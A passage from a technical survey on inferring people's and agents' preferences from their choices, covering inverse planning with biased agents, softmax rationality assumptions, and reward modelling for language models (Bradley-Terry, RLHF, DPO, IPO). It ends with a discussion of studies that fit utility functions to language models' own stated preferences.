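The method is mainly meant to help neuroscientists interpret brain activity. A follow-up, *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), uses inferred beliefs as a guide to what to look for in neural recordings. According to a seminar summary by Pitkow, the team trained an artificial neural network to forage, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and worked out how the network's activity represented them.

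### Actions that can vary continuously

A real animal also decides how fast to walk and when to stop. When actions are continuous like these, even a hard-maximising agent's behaviour can change smoothly with its beliefs. Suppose a walker briefly sees a target 3 metres away and then has to walk to it blind. She moves at 1 metre per second but believes that she moves at 1.2, so she stops after 2.5 seconds, half a metre short. If she believes her speed is v metres per second, her best stopping time is 3/v seconds, which is a smooth function of v.

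An exact maximiser would still have only one possible stopping time for each v, so the observer would get a spike instead of a usable likelihood. If the observer allows the agent's stopping times to vary around 3/v with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the log-likelihood has a slope everywhere. At a guess of 1 metre per second the slope is 37.5, so the observer should raise the guess towards 1.2.

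Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the forager method to such problems. They first train a neural network to choose actions from the agent's current belief and θ. Training uses a new θ in every episode, so the network can act for any agent in the family. The observer can then find the slope in θ by differentiating through the network. The planning is finished before the inference begins, whereas Neu and Szepesvári had to solve a new planning problem for every guess. However, any error in the trained network also affects the inferred beliefs and rewards.

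Their observer also doesn't see what the agent sees, so for each round of expectation maximisation the program draws 50 possible histories of the agent's observations and averages over them. In their test, a simulated agent steers through a virtual landscape towards a "firefly" that blinks once and disappears. It has to use the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far it has travelled. The recovered values were close to the true ones, but Kwon and colleagues had no other method to compare theirs with. The first version of the paper, from 2019, also includes an easier one-dimensional test in which the only two unknowns are how strongly the agent's actions move it and how random its movements are.

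### Donuts on the way to a café

The forager has false beliefs but sticks to its plans. Evans and colleagues study people who may also give in to temptation. Their agents walk through a small town with a Vegetarian Café, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the tempting shop.

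Both women use *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Alice is *naive*, because she expects her future self to keep to her present priorities. Beth is *sophisticated*, because she correctly predicts what she would do at the shop's door.

Suppose k is 1 and a donut gives Alice a utility of 6 when she eats it and −4 one step later, for a total of 2. A meal at the café, two steps beyond the donut shop, gives her 2 and then 4, for a total of 6.

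| Where Alice is | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before the donut shop | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 | 2/6 + 4/7 = 0.90 |
| At its door | 6 − 4/2 = 4.00 | 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.67 |

She sets out for the café but changes her mind at the door of the donut shop. With a precision of 1, she goes into the shop with probability 0.91. Suppose an observer sees her go in on nine of ten walks. A plain softmax model without discounting then gives the donut an advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2, although the café is better for her by 4. Because the log-likelihood is smooth and concave, gradient ascent finds this wrong estimate efficiently, and more walks would only make the observer more certain of it. Assuming a lower precision doesn't help, since softmax never gives the less valuable option the higher probability.

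Choices made in advance would help distinguish the two models. If Alice orders her lunch ten steps ahead, the donut is worth 0.21 to her and the café 0.52, so she chooses the café with probability 0.58. Suppose she does so in six of ten orders. A plain softmax model must use a single difference in utility for all 20 choices, 13 of which are donuts. Even with the best-fitting difference, the choices are only about one nineteenth as probable under this model as under the discounting model with Alice's true values.

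Evans and colleagues test a similar case with three walks by the same person, two to a donut shop and one that detours to the café. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, the inferred preference is for donuts, and the detour can only be explained as noise.

They also asked 50 people to judge the same three walks, and 54% thought that she preferred the café. The paper reports a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but if each person gave one answer, 7 points is the standard error and the margin is about 14. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split. It shows that many people don't judge preference only by the most frequent choice, but it is weak evidence that most people reason as the model does.

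In another experiment, 120 people rated four explanations for Alice's or Beth's walk, after seeing earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Another 71 people, who had not seen the earlier walks, wrote their own explanations. Some suggested that Alice didn't know about the closer donut shop, or that Beth had gone to the Noodle Shop and found it closed. Both the model and this second group gave more weight to false beliefs and ordinary preferences than to temptation. People's judgements are only a stand-in for the truth in these experiments, because nobody knows what an imaginary walker prefers.

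Evans and colleagues used a grid search, which needs no gradients. Softmax still helped them because it gives every possible walk some probability, so a single odd step can't rule out an explanation. Once the observer has fixed the kind of agent (naive, sophisticated or without discounting), the likelihood is smooth in the other unknowns, so an observer with a larger problem could use gradient methods.

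The grid also shows the whole range of utilities that could explain Alice's walk. The walk suggests that she values the café more than the donut, but not by enough to have resisted the donut. Many pairs of utilities fit this description, and gradient ascent would return only one of them.

### Learning the bias from data

An observer who models temptation may misjudge someone who is just bad at estimating time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that explained this by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore tried to learn from examples how a person plans, instead of choosing a bias in advance.

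An observer can't infer both a person's rewards and how they plan from behaviour without further assumptions. Someone who maximises a reward r behaves exactly like someone who minimises −r, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planning method. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the observer knows the rewards in some of these tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

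The planner in their program is a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated rounds of the Bellman equation. It takes a map and a reward and returns action probabilities. The program uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, with the rewards fixed, until its actions match the person's, and also to adjust the rewards with the weights fixed. The network contains hard maxima, but as in Neu and Szepesvári's method, these have kinks only where actions tie.

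In the experiments, simulated people moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. One planned optimally, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged where their moves would take them (one overconfident and one underconfident). Each also had a version that chose by softmax. The observer had 8,000 examples of behaviour. When it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them, it learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. When it was given no rewards, it first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

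The score is the reward that an optimal planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging the results over the six people in each group gives:

| Observer | People without noise | People with softmax noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes softmax noise | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
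| Network that learns from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that learns without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learning methods did better on average than a network with a fixed assumption. For the last row of the table, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, using log-sum-exp to make it differentiable. For the optimal person, the exact planner scored 98.1%, while the network scored 86.9% when it learned from known rewards. Without known rewards, adjusting the planner and the rewards in turn gave 86.2%, and adjusting them together gave 88.5%. Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network in place of the exact planner loses much more accuracy than learning the bias gains.

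Shah and colleagues' own results support this only for people without noise, where the exact planner led by about 9 points even though five of the six people had biases it didn't model. For people with softmax noise, it fell 44 points behind the network that learned from known rewards. The exact planner scored only 8.7% for the person whose sole fault was noise, probably because it assumed much less noise than there was. An exact planner with an estimated precision might have beaten every method in the table, but Shah's team did not test one.

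They also measured how well each method predicted the same people's actions after the walls had moved. The network that adjusted planner and rewards together, but skipped the training on optimal agents, predicted best for all 12 people. For the optimal person, it got 72.4% of the actions right, but the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner got only 25.7% of that person's actions right, but its inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers the accuracy of any method. Still, an observer can't rely on good predictions as a sign of correct rewards.

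### Assuming too much precision

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the observer assumes the wrong precision for the agent's choices. The error does little harm if the scale of the inferred utilities can adjust to compensate, but an observer often fixes that scale with a prior or a list of candidate rewards.

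Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities for Tom, who ate at the French restaurant on eight of ten evenings. Either the French restaurant is better by 2.1, which is true, or the Italian one is better by 0.2. The observer considers them equally likely beforehand.

| Assumed precision | Conclusion from the ten dinners |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 to 1 for the French restaurant |
| 1 (true) | 9.3 to 1 for the French restaurant |
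| 10 | 55 billion to 1 for the Italian restaurant |

At a precision of 10, if Tom valued the French restaurant by 2.1 more, he would almost never eat Italian, so his two Italian dinners count heavily against this hypothesis even though it is true. If he slightly preferred the Italian restaurant, he would eat French about 12% of the time, so his eight French dinners would be much less surprising than the two Italian dinners are under the true hypothesis. An observer who assumes too low a precision is less certain, but still infers that Tom prefers the French restaurant.

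Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by Δ, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), a bound that falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that assuming a low β is safe when the person never errs, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood at any β. The proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula, and the claim is too strong. If the French restaurant were better by only 0.2 and Tom always went there, a candidate of 2.1 would fit better at every positive β. Assuming too low a β can therefore exaggerate how much someone cares, though in this example the inferred utilities would still favor the French restaurant.

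They propose estimating β first, by asking people to pursue a reward the observer already knows. The slope of the log-likelihood in β is the reward of the chosen options minus the expected reward under the model, so the estimate of β rises when people do better than predicted. In simulations on small grids, they used 20 pieces of feedback to estimate β and another five to infer the reward from a list of 1,000 candidates. When people were very noisy, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β and much better than assuming a β of 1.

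They then tested whether estimating β could compensate for systematic biases. It helped when people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, although knowing the exact bias often worked much better. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes.

Short-sightedness can look like low precision. Someone who counts a reward three steps away at an eighth of its value is nearly indifferent between two such rewards, just like a far-sighted person whose precision is an eighth as high. Optimism can reverse a preference. Suppose a safe route is worth 5, while a risky one is worth 10 or −10 with equal probability. An optimist who believes the good outcome has a probability of 0.88 values the risky route at 7.6 and usually takes it. Under the correct probabilities its expected value is 0, so a softmax model that uses them predicts that she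 will favor the safe route at every positive precision. The best-fitting precision is therefore 0, and an observer using this model would conclude that she chooses at random.

A good fit doesn't guarantee the right reward. At the strongest short-sightedness tested, softmax could reproduce people's behaviour well, but about equally well with any of the candidate rewards.

The precision also affects whether an observer should ask people to demonstrate a whole route or to choose the better of two. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were precise, because each one is a choice among all possible routes. When people were noisy, comparisons were more informative, even if precision was the same for both tasks. An observer who overestimates people's precision may therefore ask for demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative.

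In one study, seven people demonstrated routes using slippery controls, and estimating β improved the rewards inferred from their demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, and it helped most when the program could choose what to ask for. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit usually is, and outside an experiment it may be hard to get people to pursue a reward that someone else has chosen.

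### Mistakes that depend on how hard the problem is

A single precision also implies that people make the same mistakes whenever the values at stake are the same. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that some good options are harder to find than others. They describe a maze in which an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and usually goes to the orange one. When the orange star is behind a complicated series of turns, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star hasn't become any longer. A softmax over the true values can't explain this change, because those values are the same as before.

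Their model gives each agent a planning budget, such as the number of steps it can look ahead. A budget is a whole number, so the likelihood has no slope in it. Jacob and colleagues estimate the probability of each budget instead:

p(a | s) = Σ_n p(budget = n) × p(a | s, budget = n)

This sum is smooth in the probabilities of the budgets, and also in the rewards if the agent chooses by softmax among the options it has examined. An observer could treat Alice's type the same way, using gradient ascent to estimate the probability that she is naive. The sum also takes little computation when the agent's planning improves step by step, because a search 20 steps deep passes through all the shallower ones.

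In a test with simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, the budget model predicted 44% of their actions correctly, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The budget model also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the softmax model estimated about the same precision for all five agents. The comparison favours the budget model because Jacob and colleagues used it to generate the data.

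The budget model was also applied to human chess games and to 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. It predicted behaviour in these games at least as well as softmax models, and the budgets it inferred were related to the players' skill and to the difficulty of the task.

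## Reward models for language models: softmax over pairs of answers

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a neural network that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. To improve its answers, developers show people, called *annotators*, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a number, called its reward, with higher rewards for answers people tend to prefer. The reward corresponds to utility, and the annotators choose between two options, as Tom did.

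Softmax with two options is called the *Bradley-Terry model*, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the *logistic function*. The precision is missing because developers set it to 1, as Bierlaire recommended for the logit.

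### How strongly each comparison pulls

Suppose an annotator prefers an answer with reward r_w to one with reward r_l. The log-likelihood of this choice is log σ(r_w − r_l). As in the example of Tom's dinners, its derivative is 1 − σ(r_w − r_l) with respect to r_w, and minus that with respect to r_l. If the model already scores the preferred answer 3 higher, it gave the choice a probability of 0.953, so the comparison raises r_w and lowers r_l with a weight of only 0.047. If the model scores the preferred answer 3 lower, the weight is 0.953.

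The rewards come out of a network, so the developer changes the network's weights instead of changing the rewards directly. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a weight φ_k is

(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) × (∂r_w/∂φ_k − ∂r_l/∂φ_k)

Suppose a network with two weights, v and w, takes only an answer's length f as input, in hundreds of words, and computes the reward v × tanh(wf), where tanh is a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With v at 2 and w at 0.5, a 100-word answer gets a reward of 0.92 and a 200-word answer gets 1.52. The model therefore gives the shorter answer a probability of 0.355 of being preferred. An annotator prefers it, so the comparison has a weight of 1 − 0.355 = 0.645.

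The reward's slope in v is 0.462 for the short answer and 0.762 for the long one. Multiplying the difference by 0.645 gives a slope of −0.193. The same calculation for w gives −0.069. A step of size 1 therefore lowers v to 1.81 and w to 0.43, and the probability of the annotator's choice rises to 0.371. A real reward model has many more weights, but a program can compute all their slopes in one backward pass through the network.

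In this example, the two answers are in the wrong order both before and after the step, so a loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs would be 1 both times, and its slope would be zero. The maximum score objective is flat between jumps in the same way. With four unknown weights, economists could still search it with a mixed-integer program, but that would be hopeless for a large network. Besides softmax, a loss that requires a minimum lead, like the one in maximum margin planning, also has a slope that can be used to train a network.

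The example also shows a weakness of learning from comparisons. The annotator may have preferred the short answer because the long one contained a factual error, but the gradient lowers the reward for length anyway, because length is the network's only input. A larger network can use more information about each answer, but it still receives only one label per comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this label doesn't reveal which quality decided the annotator's choice, so the model has to infer this from many similar comparisons. One remedy is to collect separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and safety. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains on these scores and comparisons together, and argues that reducing the error in the scores also limits the error in predicted comparisons.

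### From video clips to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The reward model gave each moment a reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the totals for the two clips. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning program learned to maximize the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone having to write down what a good backflip was.

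Annotators could also call two clips equally good. Christiano and colleagues recorded this as half a win for each. The slope of the log-likelihood in r₁ is then 0.5 − σ(r₁ − r₂), so gradient ascent moves the two rewards closer together. The researchers left out pairs that an annotator couldn't compare.

They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a person can click the wrong button however large the difference between the clips. The probability of the observed choice is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(r_w − r_l), and its logarithm has a different slope:

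| Lead of the preferred clip | Weight under plain softmax | Weight with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.042 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.439 |
| −1.5 | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

Under plain softmax, a choice that contradicts a lead of 6 produces about as large a gradient as any comparison can. With the allowance for slips, the program treats that choice as a probable slip and almost ignores it. The smoothed maximum score limited the influence of the commuter with the injured knee in a similar way, and the allowance has the same drawback. The log-likelihood is no longer concave in the rewards, and if an early guess is badly wrong, the comparisons that could correct it have little influence.

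Developers later applied the same steps to text. They usually start from a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this layer usually takes the network's state at the end of the answer as input, and that the Bradley-Terry loss is still the most common for reward models.

### Annotators who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one set of rewards explains everybody's choices. Three annotators can be enough to make this false, even if each is consistent. Suppose that one ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can match these majorities, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the annotators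 compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% split for each pair, when the true split is 67% to 33%.

If annotators see A and B together far more often than the other pairs, the best fit instead ranks A first, C second and B last. If they mostly see B and C together, it ranks B first. So the ranking depends on which pairs the developers chose to show. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists many proofs that the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the true rewards as data accumulate, but these proofs assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

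Reward models also have the red-bus problem, because they inherit the independence of irrelevant alternatives from softmax. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that this assumption can lead to a language model being rewarded for very bad behaviour. Part of the difficulty arises when annotators choose among more than two answers, because two near-copies of an answer then split its votes.

Other researchers have relaxed the Bradley-Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over an answer's quality, and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) proposes comparing two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. A pairwise model can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, but it doesn't assign each answer a single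 number that could serve as a utility.

### Training the language model with the same gradient

A reward model only scores answers. To improve the chatbot, developers usually train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to a *reference model*, a copy of it from before this training. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). For a given request, let π(y) be the probability that the language model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability. The goal is to maximise

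Σ_y π(y) r(y) − τ Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

A program can't simply pass a gradient for this goal back from the reward into the language model's weights, because an answer is a sequence of discrete words. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip both reinforcement learning and the separate reward model.

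They start from the best possible π, which has a known formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

To check it, take the logarithm and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Putting this into the goal turns it into τ log Z minus τ times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z doesn't depend on π, so the goal is highest when that divergence is zero, which is when π equals π*. The formula is another softmax, with a precision of 1/τ and with each answer weighted by its reference probability. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ, although it acts as a temperature.)

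Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to a request, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = τ log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − τ log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and treats the language model's own probabilities as the unknowns. For one comparison, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

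τ × (1 − σ(difference)) × (gradient of log π(y_w) − gradient of log π(y_l))

The weight 1 − σ is the same as before. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly when the language model's implied rewards are in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the language model could degenerate.

The comparisons don't identify the level of the rewards, but the derivation shows that π* doesn't depend on it. Adding 10 to the rewards of all answers to a request also adds 10 to τ log Z, and the two changes cancel.

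In tests on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, with language models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. The two approaches can give different results when neither the reward model nor the language model can represent the true preferences exactly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs examples in which each approach does better. In one, DPO leaves the reference model unchanged, while training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning produces a better language model. In another, the reward model fits the comparisons better than DPO can, but the language model trained on it earns less true reward than the one trained with DPO.

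### When one answer always wins

Suppose annotators compare answers A and B ten times and prefer A every time. As with Jules's peach, no finite gap between the rewards is the best one, so gradient ascent raises the gap for ever, but more and more slowly. If both rewards start at 0 and each step adds half of 1 − σ to A's reward and subtracts as much from B's, the gap grows like this:

| Steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
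|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3, the logarithm of 10. The estimated gap therefore depends on how long the program ran.

With more than two answers, whether a finite best fit exists depends on all the comparisons together. It exists only if, however the answers are split into two groups, each group has an answer that beats one in the other. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each, the choices are consistent, but A never loses, so its reward grows without limit. If C beats A instead, the choices form a cycle, and the best fit is finite, with all three rewards equal.

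Unanimity is common because annotators often compare a given pair of answers only once. Even with three comparisons, an answer that people prefer 80% of the time wins all three with probability 0.51. Sharing weights between comparisons helps, because opposite labels on similar pairs push the reward model's predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. But a large enough network can still fit every label in its training data.

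Even with the allowance for random answers, the best gap is still infinite, because the probability 0.05 + 0.9σ keeps rising with the gap without ever reaching its limit of 0.95. An observer who puts the 5% error rate in the data instead of the model, by recording each win as 95% of a win and 5% of a loss, gets a finite gap of log 19, or 2.94.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that unanimous comparisons are especially harmful in DPO. The penalty τ is meant to keep the language model close to the reference model. For a reward gap of g, the best language model multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(g/τ), so a large τ keeps this factor small. But if every comparison favors A, the fitted g is infinite, and so is g/τ. The best language model then never gives answer B, however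 large τ is, even if the evidence is a single comparison.

A separate reward model avoids this in practice because developers don't let it fit the data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues, for example, penalised large network weights and adjusted the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The reward gap stays finite, so τ still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although developers can stop its training early.

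### A bounded alternative

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that DPO and RLHF implicitly maximise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this quantity is the average of log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that an answer beats another, minus the KL penalty. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the logarithm, while raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.41. The logarithm grows without limit as q approaches 1.

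Their alternative, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), maximises the average of q itself, which can't exceed 1. For training, they derive a squared error that needs only the recorded comparisons:

(h − 1/(2τ))², where h = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

This is also smooth, but its slope changes sign at a finite target. When h is below 1/(2τ), a gradient step raises the odds of the preferred answer, and when h is above it, a step lowers them. If the two answers have won some comparisons each, the steps pull in both directions and settle at a smaller h. For answers A and B and a τ of 1, each method multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by:

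| Share of comparisons that A wins | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.63 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.65 |

If the two answers are the only ones and start out equally probable, IPO with a τ of 1 gives A a probability of 0.62 after unanimous comparisons in its favor. The probability is 0.51 with a τ of 10 and 0.993 with a τ of 0.1, so τ again controls how far the language model moves from its starting probabilities.

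Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on problems with three or four possible answers. When A beat B and C, and B beat C, DPO ended up always giving A for every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large. Two of their other examples are less convincing. One is supposed to show that DPO drives the probability of an answer that never wins to zero, but both comparisons they print are between the other two answers. The third answer doesn't enter either loss for these comparisons, so a comparison that it lost is probably missing.

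In the other example, with four answers, DPO chooses the first because it beats the second 99% of the time. IPO chooses the fourth, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. But if all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers by their total wins, because the predicted and observed totals must match at the maximum of the likelihood. The fourth answer has the most wins, so a fully trained DPO should have chosen it too. The result may come from how the comparisons were sampled or from stopping training early.

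A prior is another way to handle unanimous data, and unlike IPO it lets the estimated reward gap grow with the number of comparisons. Suppose the prior for the gap is the bell curve from Tom's posterior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The most probable gap is 1.04 if A wins one comparison out of one, 2.65 if it wins ten out of ten, and 4.48 if it wins a hundred out of a hundred. IPO's target h is the same in all three cases. This limits how far one comparison can move the language model, but a hundred comparisons that agree can't move it any further.

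*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) analyses a simpler safeguard for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. Whenever a gradient step makes the weight vector longer than a set limit, the program shrinks it back to that limit. The log-likelihood is concave for such rewards, so the program finds the best weights within the limit. If the comparisons are unanimous, however, the limit determines how large the estimated rewards are.

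### A smooth rule that ends in a hard one

Without a prior or a limit, the rewards grow forever, but the ratios between the weights converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives the values they converge to when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some set of weights gives every preferred answer a higher reward than the rejected one.

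Suppose the features are an answer's correctness and its politeness, with weights c and p. In a hundred comparisons, the preferred answer is 3 points more correct and 1 point less polite, so it scores higher by 3c − p. In one other comparison, the preferred answer is 1 point less correct and 2 points more polite, so it scores higher by 2p − c. If c and p are both 1, these differences are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so the data are separable.

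The *maximum-margin* weights are the smallest ones, measured by c² + p², that make every lead at least 1. Here they are 0.6 for correctness and 0.8 for politeness, which make both leads exactly 1. Soudry and colleagues prove that after many steps of gradient descent, the weights are approximately

(maximum-margin weights) × log(number of steps) + a correction that grows much more slowly

so their ratio approaches the maximum-margin ratio. The reason is the weight 1 − σ. Once a lead m is large, 1 − σ(m) is almost exactly exp(−m), so a comparison with a small lead pulls far harder than one with a large lead. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the comparisons with the smallest leads, and these are the ones that determine the maximum-margin weights.

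For the example, with a step size of 0.004, the ratio of politeness to correctness develops roughly as follows:

| Steps | Politeness weight ÷ correctness weight |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.19 |
| Limit | 1.33 |

After about 400 steps, the preferred answer has the higher reward in both kinds of comparison. The hundred similar comparisons dominate at first, but eventually they count no more than the single different one. The maximum-margin rule, like the inequalities of Ng and Russell, uses only which comparisons occurred, not how often. In the limit, gradient ascent on a smooth likelihood therefore gives the same answer as a hard rule, and the frequencies, which were a reason for assuming softmax, no longer affect the result.

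Convergence to the maximum-margin ratio is extremely slow. The distance to it shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why further training can improve predictions even when the loss is already tiny. A program stopped after any realistic number of steps may therefore be far from the limit. The limit also depends on the algorithm. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, can lead to different weights. The theorem covers deep networks only in a restricted case, so for a large reward model it suggests what can happen but doesn't predict the final rewards.

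### The choices of language models themselves

Language models can also make the choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing from a list of 500 that included "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to reply with "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers asked every question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

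They fitted a random-utility model with Thurstone's normal noise. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and its own variance s², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If two means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the language model chooses the better outcome with probability 0.92. If both standard deviations are 2, the probability is 0.64. The separate variances allow some outcomes to produce more erratic choices than others, which a single precision would not. The formula is smooth in all the means and variances, so gradient methods can fit them.

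With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random set of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then chose new pairs whose mean utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions. The logic is the same as for offering a very precise Tom two nearly equal restaurants.

They found that the choices of larger models fitted a utility function better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

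To get such exchange rates, they fitted the curve a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. The rates are very sensitive to errors in these utilities. If a is 0.5 and the estimate of b for one country is too high by 0.5, the exchange rate changes by a factor of e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7.

The order of the options mattered too. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, which turns such replies into a 50% preference and improves the fit. They conclude that the models use a fixed letter to express indifference. But a simple habit of favouring one letter would also decide the choice only when the outcomes are nearly equal, and averaging would cancel it, so the better fit doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

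Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to choices that seven newer language models made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. However, the paper's behavioural experiments found a gap between these utilities and what the models do.

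*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes the related criticism that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, since they asked language models about imaginary outcomes, and that a model may choose differently when it faces a real task. The paper cites Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to make language models work harder by offering outcomes they prefer and found no reliable effect. It also cites a study of actual choices that found only moderate coherence.

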